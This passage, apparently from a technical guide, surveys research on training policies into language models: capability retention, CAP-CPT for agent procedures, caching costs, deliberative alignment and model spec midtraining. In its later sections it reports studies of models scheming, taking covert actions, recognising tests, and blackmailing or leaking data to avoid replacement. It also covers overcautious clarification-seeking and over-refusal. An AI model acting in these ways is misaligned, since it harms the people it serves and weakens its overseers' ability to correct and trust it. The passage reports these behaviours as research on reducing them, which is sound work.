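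*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* applied the same idea to the experiments that had made SFT look destructive. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on general knowledge questions with a high learning rate and large batches, gained 9.3 points on that task and lost an average of 33.0 elsewhere. With a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size, it gained 12.1 points on the task and 0.55 elsewhere. With reinforcement learning, it gained 12.0 points on the task and lost 1.2 elsewhere.

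A lower learning rate didn't always solve the problem. Even with the best settings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 9.9 points on average when trained on questions from the American bar exam, with drops of about 19 in mathematics and 23 on IFEval. With SDFT, the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the model learned more on this task and lost only 5.4 points on average.

The same experiments show that a company can't rely on multiple-choice tests to find the damage. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20–49 points on tests where the model writes an answer, but by only 3–8 points on multiple-choice tests. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the bad runs from the good ones.

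The paper's search for a good learning rate took four runs per task instead of 21. It starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, lowers the rate if the average loss of ability exceeds 2 points and raises it otherwise, then tries a larger batch. It found the best settings on two of the three tasks and came within 3 points of the best combined score on the third, the bar exam. All these experiments taught new tasks, so a company training a model on a policy would have to measure adherence and over-refusal instead of the gain on the task.

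### Did the elaborate methods face a well-tuned baseline?

Sun and colleagues report results for full training at only one learning rate, 0.000001. That is as low as the rate Lin and colleagues recommend, so it isn't obviously a poor choice. Full training still lost 12 points on IFEval, so a low rate alone doesn't always preserve capability. But projection also shortens the gradient (from 5 to 4 in the two-weight example), so some of OGPSA's benefit could come from smaller steps. To separate the effects, someone would have to train with and without projection at several learning rates and compare capability at equal levels of safety.

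Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 for every selection method and for the full dataset. A lower rate or an earlier stop might have preserved much of the ability that the model lost when trained on all the pairs, so the comparison with the full dataset probably overstates BALIGN's advantage. The comparison with other 5% selections is fairer because all of them trained for about the same number of steps.

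Papers that favour the simple remedy can also make unfair comparisons. Lin and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at the same two learning rates as full models, and the adapters reached only 18% and 27% medical accuracy. Adapters usually need a much higher rate (Sun and colleagues used 0.0001), so these results are weak evidence about LoRA.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested its rival, SDFT, more carefully. It trained SDFT at five or six learning rates for each model and dataset and compared every result with its own method's, to check that a poor learning rate didn't explain SDFT's weaker scores.

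### Six training objectives and a growing budget

The choice of loss may also matter more as training goes on. In January 2026, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained LoRA adapters on the same harmless tasks with six objectives:

- SFT
- DPO
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss
- SFT with a penalty for moving away from the starting model (KL regularization)
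- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt
- inoculation prompting, in which half of the training prompts explicitly ask for some bad behaviour, so that the model ties it to the request and doesn't adopt it in general

After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks under all six training objectives. At 200,000 tokens and above, vulnerability differed by objective and rose most steeply under SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with 9.3% of jailbreaks succeeding, compared with 60.0% and 8.7% for ORPO. At the largest token counts, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting also made the model agree more often with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements, while ORPO and KL regularization did not.

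The ranking is less stable than this suggests. Averaged over all budgets and attacks on the mathematics task, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time against SFT, 10.1% against inoculation prompting and 11.5% against KL regularization. On legal questions, all six averages were between 11.8% and 12.3%, well within the margins of error. The training data also differed slightly, since DPO and ORPO used unsafe rejected answers that SFT did not use. All six objectives used the same learning rate, so some may simply have changed the model more per token.

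Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran six tests unrelated to the training task, including TruthfulQA and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. These scores stayed fairly stable during training under most objectives. None of the six tests covers programming or instruction following, so the study is better evidence about the loss of safety than about the alignment tax. It also suggests that a company should repeat its tests whenever it trains for longer, because a comparison of methods on a short trial run may not hold for the full one.

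### A capability limit in an automated search

AI agents can now search for training methods themselves, which makes a firm limit on capability loss more important. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best methods improved results on a test the agents never saw. They also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, although the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

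The study did limit capability loss. A separate program tested every trained model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and disqualified the method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the starting model's. A gain on one test couldn't offset such a drop on another. The safety score also limited this kind of trade-off. For each safety test, the program computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 average 0.4, but their geometric mean is 0, so a method that left one test unimproved scored zero.

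The capability limit is lenient, however, because two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. With 500 questions and scores near 80%, each interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so a model would have to lose about 7 points before it was sure to be disqualified. The agents had no incentive to preserve more capability than the rule required, and an automated search over many methods could favour those that gain safety by losing a few points of capability. A company that copies this design should therefore use a stricter limit, such as the 2 points on the tutor's sheet, with enough questions to enforce it. It should also retest the winning method on fresh capability questions, since the best of about 150 attempts may have passed partly by luck.

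## Long procedural policies for agents: continued pretraining on the policy

The tutor's rule fits in a paragraph, as do the company policies that PBSuite put in prompts. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a booking database, needs a much longer policy because the policy has to specify which tool to call, with which values and under what conditions. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that real policies can reach about 50,000 tokens, although companies don't publish exact figures. The prompt has to include the whole policy on every call to the model.

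The team, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, trained such policies into two open models so that a short identifier could replace the policy text. The weaker model went from very poor to good at following the procedures. The stronger model performed about as well as it already had with the policy in its prompt, but it lost most of its ability to follow a changed policy.

### Why nested conditions hurt most

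One of the team's examples comes from tau-Bench, a test in which agents handle requests to an airline or a shop. The airline's policy sets the number of free checked bags by both membership tier and cabin class. A silver member with an economy ticket gets two free bags, and one such customer asked to add a second. Claude 4 Sonnet changed the customer's flights correctly but then charged for the bag.

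To study such errors, Liu and colleagues built a generator called CC-Gen. It fills in templates to produce a policy, databases, tools, customer requests and the correct sequence of actions for each request. The user sets the number of tasks in the policy and the depth of its conditions. A policy with 12 tasks also requires 12 values, or arguments, for each task. At a depth of one, an argument depends on a single if–else condition. At a depth of three, that condition contains a second, which contains a third. The agent succeeds only if every action is correct.

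The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-32B with the policy in its prompt.

| Tasks in the policy | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Nesting does the most damage when there are many arguments, because the errors compound. If the model gets each of 12 arguments right independently with probability a, then

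success rate = a¹².

Because scoring is all-or-nothing, a fall in accuracy per argument from 97.2% to 83.2% is enough to cut the success rate from 0.71 to 0.11. Three nested conditions can have eight outcomes, and a mistake at any level gives a wrong value. The number of databases had little effect. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.91 with three databases and 0.88 with ten.

Policies with deeper nesting are also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. The exact scores are also uncertain, because Qwen3-8B scores 0.59 in one of the paper's tables and 0.85 in another for what appears to be the same setting, though both tables show the same decline.

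Stronger models lose less accuracy when policies are deeply nested. A companion study from the same two institutions, *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested models on decision trees about pictures of coloured blocks. When the trees went from two levels to six, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 72.0% to 13.2%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell only from 98.1% to 90.1%. Both models are now well over a year old, so nesting is probably a smaller problem for the best current models.

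### One refund rule, step by step

The training method is called Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining (CAP-CPT). Continued pretraining trains a model to predict every word of new documents, as in its original pretraining. Midtraining on documents about a model's values works similarly, but CAP-CPT uses documents about procedures.

Suppose the tutoring company also has a billing agent, with this invented refund policy, #R27:

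*Refunds reach the customer's card within five working days. State the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying. Refuse refunds on packages bought more than 90 days ago. For newer packages, annual subscribers get back the full price of unused lessons. Monthly subscribers get the full price in the first 14 days and half of it after that.*

The policy then goes through five steps.

1. **Sorting.** The model that is about to be trained reads the policy and sorts its rules into four kinds: factual, behavioural, simple conditional and complex conditional.
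2. **Writing training text.** The model generates different material for each kind, as the table below shows.
3. **Continued pretraining.** The model trains on all this text, plus the solved requests from step 4. The loss has the same form as in SFT but counts every token, including the customer's question.
4. **SFT.** The model trains on complete records of solved requests. In one, the agent looks up a package, works out the refund and calls the payment tool with the right amount. The loss now counts only the agent's own reasoning and actions.
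5. **Use.** The prompt contains "#R27" instead of the policy. A separate system chooses the identifier that suits the request.

| Kind of rule | Part of #R27 | Training text | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Five working days | Paraphrases, and questions about when the money arrives | Under 1,000 question–answer pairs for the whole policy, covering all four kinds |
| Behavioural | Agreement before paying | Examples of an agent that names the amount and waits for a yes | 1,000 per rule |
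| Simple conditional | The 90-day limit | Simulated cases on both sides of the limit | 5,000 per rule |
| Complex conditional | The type of subscription and the 14 days | Simulated cases with customers drawn from the database | 5,000 per rule |

A simulated case for the last rule might involve a monthly subscriber who paid $300 for ten lessons, has used four and asks for a refund after 20 days. The six remaining lessons are worth $180, but more than 14 days have passed, so the refund is $90. A policy with five tasks and five arguments per task can produce up to 125,000 such cases.

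The sorting step misses many rules. On tau-Bench policies, it found all the complex conditional rules that Liu and colleagues had labelled, but only 60% of the factual ones and 55% of the behavioural ones. A missed rule gets no training text of its own. If the step missed the rule about asking before paying, the billing agent might still pay the right amounts, so its success rate wouldn't reveal the problem. A company should therefore check the sorted list against the policy by hand.

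### Gains over SFT alone

The next table gives success rates for policies with five tasks. The column headings from 1,000 to 30,000 are the number of solved requests used for SFT.

| Model and nesting | Policy in prompt | Training | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one level | 0.07 | SFT | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
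| Qwen2.5-32B, three levels | 0.01 | SFT | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| | | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, one level | 0.82 | SFT | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| | | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B, three levels | 0.53 | SFT | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| | | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

CAP-CPT helps most when solved requests are scarce or the nesting is deep. At three levels of nesting, Qwen2.5-32B did better with CAP-CPT and 5,000 solved requests than with SFT on 30,000. However, CAP-CPT also adds up to 125,000 simulated cases, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of data. The simulated cases are easy to generate, whereas the team wrote the reasoning in the solved requests by hand.

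The abstract's "gains up to 41% and 22%" for Qwen3-32B are in percentage points. The score rises from 0.03 to 0.44 at one level with 1,000 solved requests, and from 0.17 to 0.39 at three levels with 10,000. According to the introduction, the gain is over 10% in all scenarios, but it is only two points at one level with 30,000 solved requests. Every result comes from a single training run.

In this table, training never raised Qwen3-32B above its prompted score. Liu and colleagues suggest that training overwrites reasoning habits that already worked. In support of this, SFT on Qwen3-32B's own reasoning, combined with CAP-CPT, raised its three-level score from 0.47 to 0.58, above the 0.53 from prompting. This fits the finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers.

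The simulated cases help less than one might expect from how many there are. Without them, Qwen3-32B scored 0.44 at three levels with 30,000 solved requests, compared with 0.47 for the full method and 0.36 for SFT alone. The paper is inconsistent about whether this version left out all the simulated cases or only some. Using all the generated text for SFT instead of continued pretraining gave 0.42, so both the text and the training method seem to matter.

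Deeply nested procedures also remain difficult for agents after reinforcement learning. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent for following the required procedure. This training raised compliance by 21.3 points across the full benchmark, but the agent still failed at procedures that combine nested loops with branches.

A company may be able to avoid the problem by moving the conditions into software. Under the airline policy in tau-Bench, the agent has to check certain rules because the booking system doesn't. A real billing system could calculate the refund from just a customer number. The agent would then need to learn when to call the tool and to ask before paying.

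### tau-Bench and retained capability

For the tau-Bench experiment, Qwen3-32B attempted 500 training tasks, and the team used its 282 successes for SFT. The team simplified the test by having the customer state the whole request at the start. On the shop tasks, the model succeeded 26.96% of the time with the policy in its prompt, 23.48% after SFT alone and 28.70% after CAP-CPT and SFT. Training shortened the input by 34.8%, compared with up to 97.3% on the generated policies.

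These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115, so the improvement over prompting is two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, since *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits found answers that contradict the benchmark's own policies. Still, the result suggests that a company can remove a short policy from the prompt without a large loss, even with few solved requests.

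The only test of general ability was IFEval. Qwen3-32B scored 44.4% before training and between 42.7% and 46.5% after CAP-CPT and SFT, depending on the amount of data. The differences are within noise, since the standard error on 541 prompts is about 2 points. But the starting score is suspiciously low, since Thinking Machines measured 85% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The way the team ran the test may have hidden a loss.

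In the companion study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on just 451 examples of a tool-use policy. After SFT with written-out reasoning, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 31.7% to 10.4%, about the same as random guessing. With their full method, which adds continued pretraining before SFT and reinforcement learning after it, the model scored 35.8%, but its accuracy at recognising harmful answers still fell from 87.2% to 76.8%. Both versions would exceed the tutoring company's limit of a 2-point drop on any test.

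### What happens when a rule changes

A company that has trained its refund policy into a model will sooner or later change the policy. Liu and colleagues test two ways of telling the model about the change without retraining it:

- **Override:** the prompt gives the old identifier and the parts that have changed, such as "#R27, but monthly subscribers now get three-quarters after 14 days". The customer with six unused lessons should now receive $135 instead of $90.
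- **Substitution:** the prompt contains a complete new policy that the model has never seen, and the model should follow that instead of the one it learned.

The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates for policies with five tasks and three levels of nesting. Before training, the model scored 0.53 with a complete policy in its prompt.

| Test | Training | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
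| Override | SFT | 0.00 | 0.02 or less | 0.00 |
| | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Substitution | SFT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | CAP-CPT + SFT | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The substitution result shows a serious loss of capability. The starting model could follow an unfamiliar policy about half the time, and the trained model can hardly do so, even though its IFEval score stayed the same. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a particular format, which is evidently a different skill from working through a long procedure.

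The model also gets worse at describing the policy with more SFT. On questions about the policy's details, it scored 0.59 after CAP-CPT and SFT on 1,000 solved requests, but 0.13 after SFT on 30,000, even though its success at the tasks kept rising. During SFT, the model seems to learn the solutions to particular tasks more than the rules behind them. A billing agent trained this way might pay the correct refund but give the customer a wrong explanation.

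Reinforcement learning may fix much of the override problem. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model answers each training question several times, half the time with the policy in its prompt. The update treats all the answers as if the model had written them without the policy, so the model can learn from good answers it would rarely have produced on its own. On the tool-use policy, the best version scored 81.1 normally and 63.0 when some rules had changed, compared with 54.5 and 38.7 for SFT. On decision trees that included pictures, it scored about 85% in both cases. The models were smaller and the policies were different, so the method might not do as well on CC-Gen's policies.

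### When training costs less than prompting

Training a policy into the weights costs money once and saves money on every call. Let C be the training cost, L the number of policy tokens that training removes from the prompt, and p the price per input token. After n calls the company has saved n × L × p, so it breaks even when

n = C / (L × p).

Suppose training costs $2,000 and removes 50,000 tokens from each prompt, and input tokens cost $1 per million. Each call then costs 5 cents less, so the company breaks even after 40,000 calls.

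Prompt caching usually makes the saving much smaller. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token, which the provider can store and reuse when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reading stored text, but 1.25 times the normal price for storing it for five minutes and twice for storing it for an hour. At a tenth of the normal price, the policy costs half a cent per call, and breaking even takes 400,000 calls.

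| Policy and caching | Cost of the policy per call | Calls to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens, no caching | $0.05 | 40,000 |
| 50,000 tokens, 90% of calls read the cache and 10% store it for five minutes | $0.011 | 186,000 |
| 50,000 tokens, every call reads the cache | $0.005 | 400,000 |
| 100-token rule, no caching | $0.0001 | 20 million |

An agent usually makes several calls to handle one customer, so 400,000 calls might serve only 50,000 customers at eight calls each. Cost savings alone almost never justify training a model on a short rule like the tutor's.

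Measured savings from caching are close to the listed discounts. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a research agent with 50,000-token prompts, caching cut the cost of a session by 89% with GPT-5.2 and 88% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saving was 54% with the older GPT-4o, which had a smaller discount.

But caching fails easily. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults in ten popular agent programs, and 108 produced no error message. In another program, the developer had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of the prompt, so every prompt began differently and the provider could never reuse the stored results. Giving only the date fixed the problem. A company should check its caching before it pays for training, because fixing the cache may save most of the money that training would.

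The $2,000 is also a guess, since Liu and colleagues give no training cost. At $2 per processor-hour, it would pay for about five days on the eight H100 graphics processors they used, leaving nothing for writing solved requests or testing. The cost also recurs, because a model that doesn't handle overrides well has to be retrained whenever the policy changes. If each retraining costs $1,000, a company with full caching needs another 200,000 calls to recover that amount.

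Longer answers could also cancel the saving. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) suggests that fine-tuned models tend to write out the procedures they have learned before applying them. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and for GPT-5.2 they cost eight times as much in January 2026. At $8 per million output tokens, 625 extra tokens per answer would use up the half-cent saved.

The break-even formula also assumes that the trained model works as well as the prompted one. With three levels of nesting and hand-written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate was 6 percentage points lower after training. If that gap persisted, the extra failures would outweigh the 5 cents saved per request whenever a failed request costs the company more than 83 cents. With full caching, the threshold falls to about 8 cents, which is less than the cost of almost any wrong refund.

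## Teaching the reasons behind a policy before fine-tuning: model spec midtraining

The generated documents in the previous experiments taught agents which steps to take. Model spec midtraining, which Anthropic and researchers in its fellowship programme published in May 2026, also teaches a model why its rules exist. (A model spec is a developer's rulebook for its models.) The model trains first on documents that discuss the policy and its reasons, then on example conversations. The aim is for the model to behave well in situations that neither the rules nor the examples cover. The researchers compared this method with deliberative alignment, an older method that teaches a policy through the model's own reasoning.

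### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for the company's o-series of reasoning models. Until then, developers had mostly used a written safety policy to label or grade answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the results. OpenAI wanted the model to know the rules and to have time to apply them. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
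2. It adds the relevant part of the policy to the prompt for each request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, which can read the policy, filters out poor results.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that can read the policy.

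Step 3 minimises

−log p(c, y | x),

where x is the request, and c and y are the reasoning and answer that the model wrote with the policy in view. This is close to context distillation, except that the reasoning is part of the target. For the writing tutor, the reasoning might say that the policy allows naming a fault but not rewriting the sentence. The trained model has to recall that rule from memory.

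The first model trained with deliberative alignment, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading 2024 models without refusing more harmless requests. But these models differed in far more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

OpenAI later used the method to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles against covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to the task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Apollo Research, OpenAI's partner in the study, cautions that the improvement is harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising such tests.

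Other groups have used a strong reasoning model to write the examples for a weaker one, as a company with a small open model might. A poor choice of teacher can reduce the trained model's capability. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on reasoning from seven teachers. When the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48–57%. The trained models also kept some unsafe behaviour from before training. In many cases where one answer was unsafe, more than half of eight fresh attempts were safe, so a company that samples a single answer per request gets only a rough estimate of the model's safety.

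### Two values from the same cheese

The same example conversations can fit several motives, and better reasoning doesn't remove this weakness. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with conversations they wrote, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American products.

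The researchers then wrote two rulebooks, one for each explanation, and generated documents about each. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set of documents, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

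A rough way to understand the result is Bayes' rule:

odds of affordability over America after the examples = odds before × P(examples | affordability) / P(examples | America).

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the last ratio is 1, so the examples don't change the odds set by the documents. A language model doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation explains why documents can matter so much when examples are ambiguous.

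The tutor's examples are ambiguous too. An assistant that explains a comma splice instead of correcting it may be doing so to help the student learn, or just to avoid work. If a student asks for ten practice sentences, an assistant trying to help the student learn would write them, but one avoiding work might decline, even though the policy allows the request.

A company needs a language model to write the documents, and the documents should vary widely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produces documents about Claude's constitution to train its production models. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It drafts documents for each subtype, and a new instance rewrites every draft using the constitution as a reference. A final scoring step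 removes documents that contradict the constitution. For the tutor, the documents might include a parent's complaint that the assistant won't fix a paragraph, with a teacher's reply explaining why.

### Harmful actions in unfamiliar situations

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. They had models act as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can leak confidential information or endanger an employee to prevent this. In their rulebook, they explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The example conversations were single exchanges with no tools, very unlike the test. The table shows how often the agents took harmful actions.

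| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning (the deliberative-alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The baseline includes the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but not the reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's full method might do better. Midtraining's advantage over this baseline is 43 points for Qwen2.5 but only seven for Qwen3.

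Both models had finished their ordinary assistant training before they saw the documents, so "midtraining" is a loose name for this part of the study. Its results are encouraging for companies, which usually start from a finished assistant, but the tests cover a narrow kind of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures, including agents that sabotage code or assist with fraud.

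Midtraining reduced the number of example conversations needed for a given result. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The midtrained Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to match training on examples alone. Qwen3 needed a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth as many with it. These figures come from one training run per setting.

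The largest possible saving in this range is 64-fold (80,000 ÷ 1,250), so a 60-fold saving must replace about 75,000 examples with about 1,250. If an example has 500 tokens, that removes roughly 37 million tokens of training, slightly less than the 41 million that the documents add. Midtraining therefore saves little computation, if any. It saves labour if people check every example by hand but only a sample of the documents.

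The tutoring company would probably never write 75,000 examples, and nobody tested whether 1,250 could be cut to 100. At $8 per million output tokens, writing the 41 million tokens of documents costs $328, and rewriting every document doubles that to $656. This fits the $5,000 budget for the first version of the tutor but would use about two-thirds of the $1,000 allowed for each later change to the rule.

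Midtraining's advantage can disappear when there are many fine-tuning examples. On Qwen3, training on examples with reasoning eventually worked about as well as midtraining plus examples, and both led to almost no harmful actions. With scores that low, the test was too easy to separate the two methods, so a harder one might still show a difference.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

The same method can measure how the wording of a policy affects the trained model. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a rulebook with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer versions were equal in length, and the training used the same number of tokens for all three.

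Both longer versions reduced harmful actions and policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. The table shows the rate of misuse, with invented versions of the tutor's rule to illustrate the three styles.

| Style | How the tutor's rule might read | Misuse, Qwen2.5 | Misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | Do not rewrite any sentence of a student's essay. | 20% | 6% |
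| Rules with subrules | The same, plus: do not finish a sentence, translate one into the essay's language, or offer an "example" that the student could paste in. | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | The same, plus: students learn by repairing their own sentences, and teachers need to know whose writing they are grading. | 2% | 0% |

A tutor trained only on the rule could decide that a corrected paragraph counts as an explanation. The reasons for the rule make that interpretation much harder to defend, because a corrected paragraph leaves the student nothing to fix.

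A company should still keep its detailed rules, because reasons about how students learn can't determine whether the tutor may supply four consecutive words or five. It seems sensible to state each rule, give the reason for it, and add subrules for the boundary cases the company already knows about, although Li and colleagues did not test that combination.

An Anthropic experiment in 2023 found a similar trade-off, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). A single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity, produced a fairly well-behaved model, but more specific principles gave the developers better control over particular behaviours.

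Reasons also help when they appear in the example answers. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant declined to do something unethical. Harmful actions in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%, but they fell to about 3% when the training answers discussed the ethics of the decision. A 3-million-token dataset in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice did as well as the largest version of the refusal data, which had 85 million tokens. A company could try this before it generates millions of tokens of documents.

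Training on one trait at a time can make a model overuse that trait. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team had more success with a document that explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to apply them. For the tutor, such a document would cover the email to a teacher as well as the essay.

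### A constitution for a 120-billion-parameter model

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes how a team led by Desiree Cho tested the approach on a much larger model. The researchers extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about them. They then trained Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on an even mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining data. They trained a control model on the ordinary data alone.

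The collection has 394 million tokens, counting two versions of the same documents. One version, with 258 million tokens, includes passages of explicit reasoning about the values, and the other, with 137 million, leaves them out. The team also varied the order of the documents, putting the most central values first for some models.

The researchers measured blackmail in a test like the one for email agents. The models that had read about the constitution blackmailed less often than the control at every stage:

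- 18.5 percentage points less after midtraining
- 18.7 points less after SFT
- 17.5 points less after further training on school mathematics

They also gave better answers to unfamiliar questions about AI safety at all three stages. The documents limited blackmail, but the SFT that followed increased it in every model, including the control.

Neither the order of the documents nor the explicit reasoning added to them had much lasting effect. This is consistent with the finding that reasons help. Anthropic's constitution explains its own rules, so even documents without the added reasoning probably conveyed some of its reasons.

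Some of the gains disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the models had done better than the control when a user pressed them over two turns, when values conflicted, and when the test compared their behaviour with and without monitoring. Losing these gains is a serious limitation for a company, because PBSuite found that policies in prompts fail mostly under pressure from users, where constitutional midtraining gave no lasting help.

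### When later training points the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied how easily later examples can override the documents. The researchers invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers that maximise profit. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

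As in the cheese experiment, the documents, which contained 190 million tokens, determined the outcome. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 can change the odds. Even if each were only twice as probable under the profit motive, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by 2¹⁶⁴, or about 10⁴⁹. A few contrary examples should have less effect on the tutor, because most of its examples would show the assistant declining to edit, which is direct evidence for the rule. A company should still search its training data for answers that break the policy, because a few could matter more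 than a large collection of documents.

Asking the model about its policy would not reveal the damage, because the model trained with the 164 conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one trained without them.

The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the documents covered all seven. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, even without the documents. On the other two, midtraining raised adherence from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses only in general terms, without worked cases. A company that relied on documents alone for part of its policy could therefore expect frequent violations of that part.

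Results differ on whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and that the effect weakened but persisted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same idea on a model similar to o4-mini, using 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents. After reasoning training, models trained on documents about good AIs behaved about as well in realistic agent tests as models trained on documents about bad AIs. At Anthropic, however, fictional stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

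The type of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. OpenAI trained its model on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training, while Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught. The documents also differed, as OpenAI's were about fictional AIs and did not discuss a rulebook.

### What the capability tests could detect

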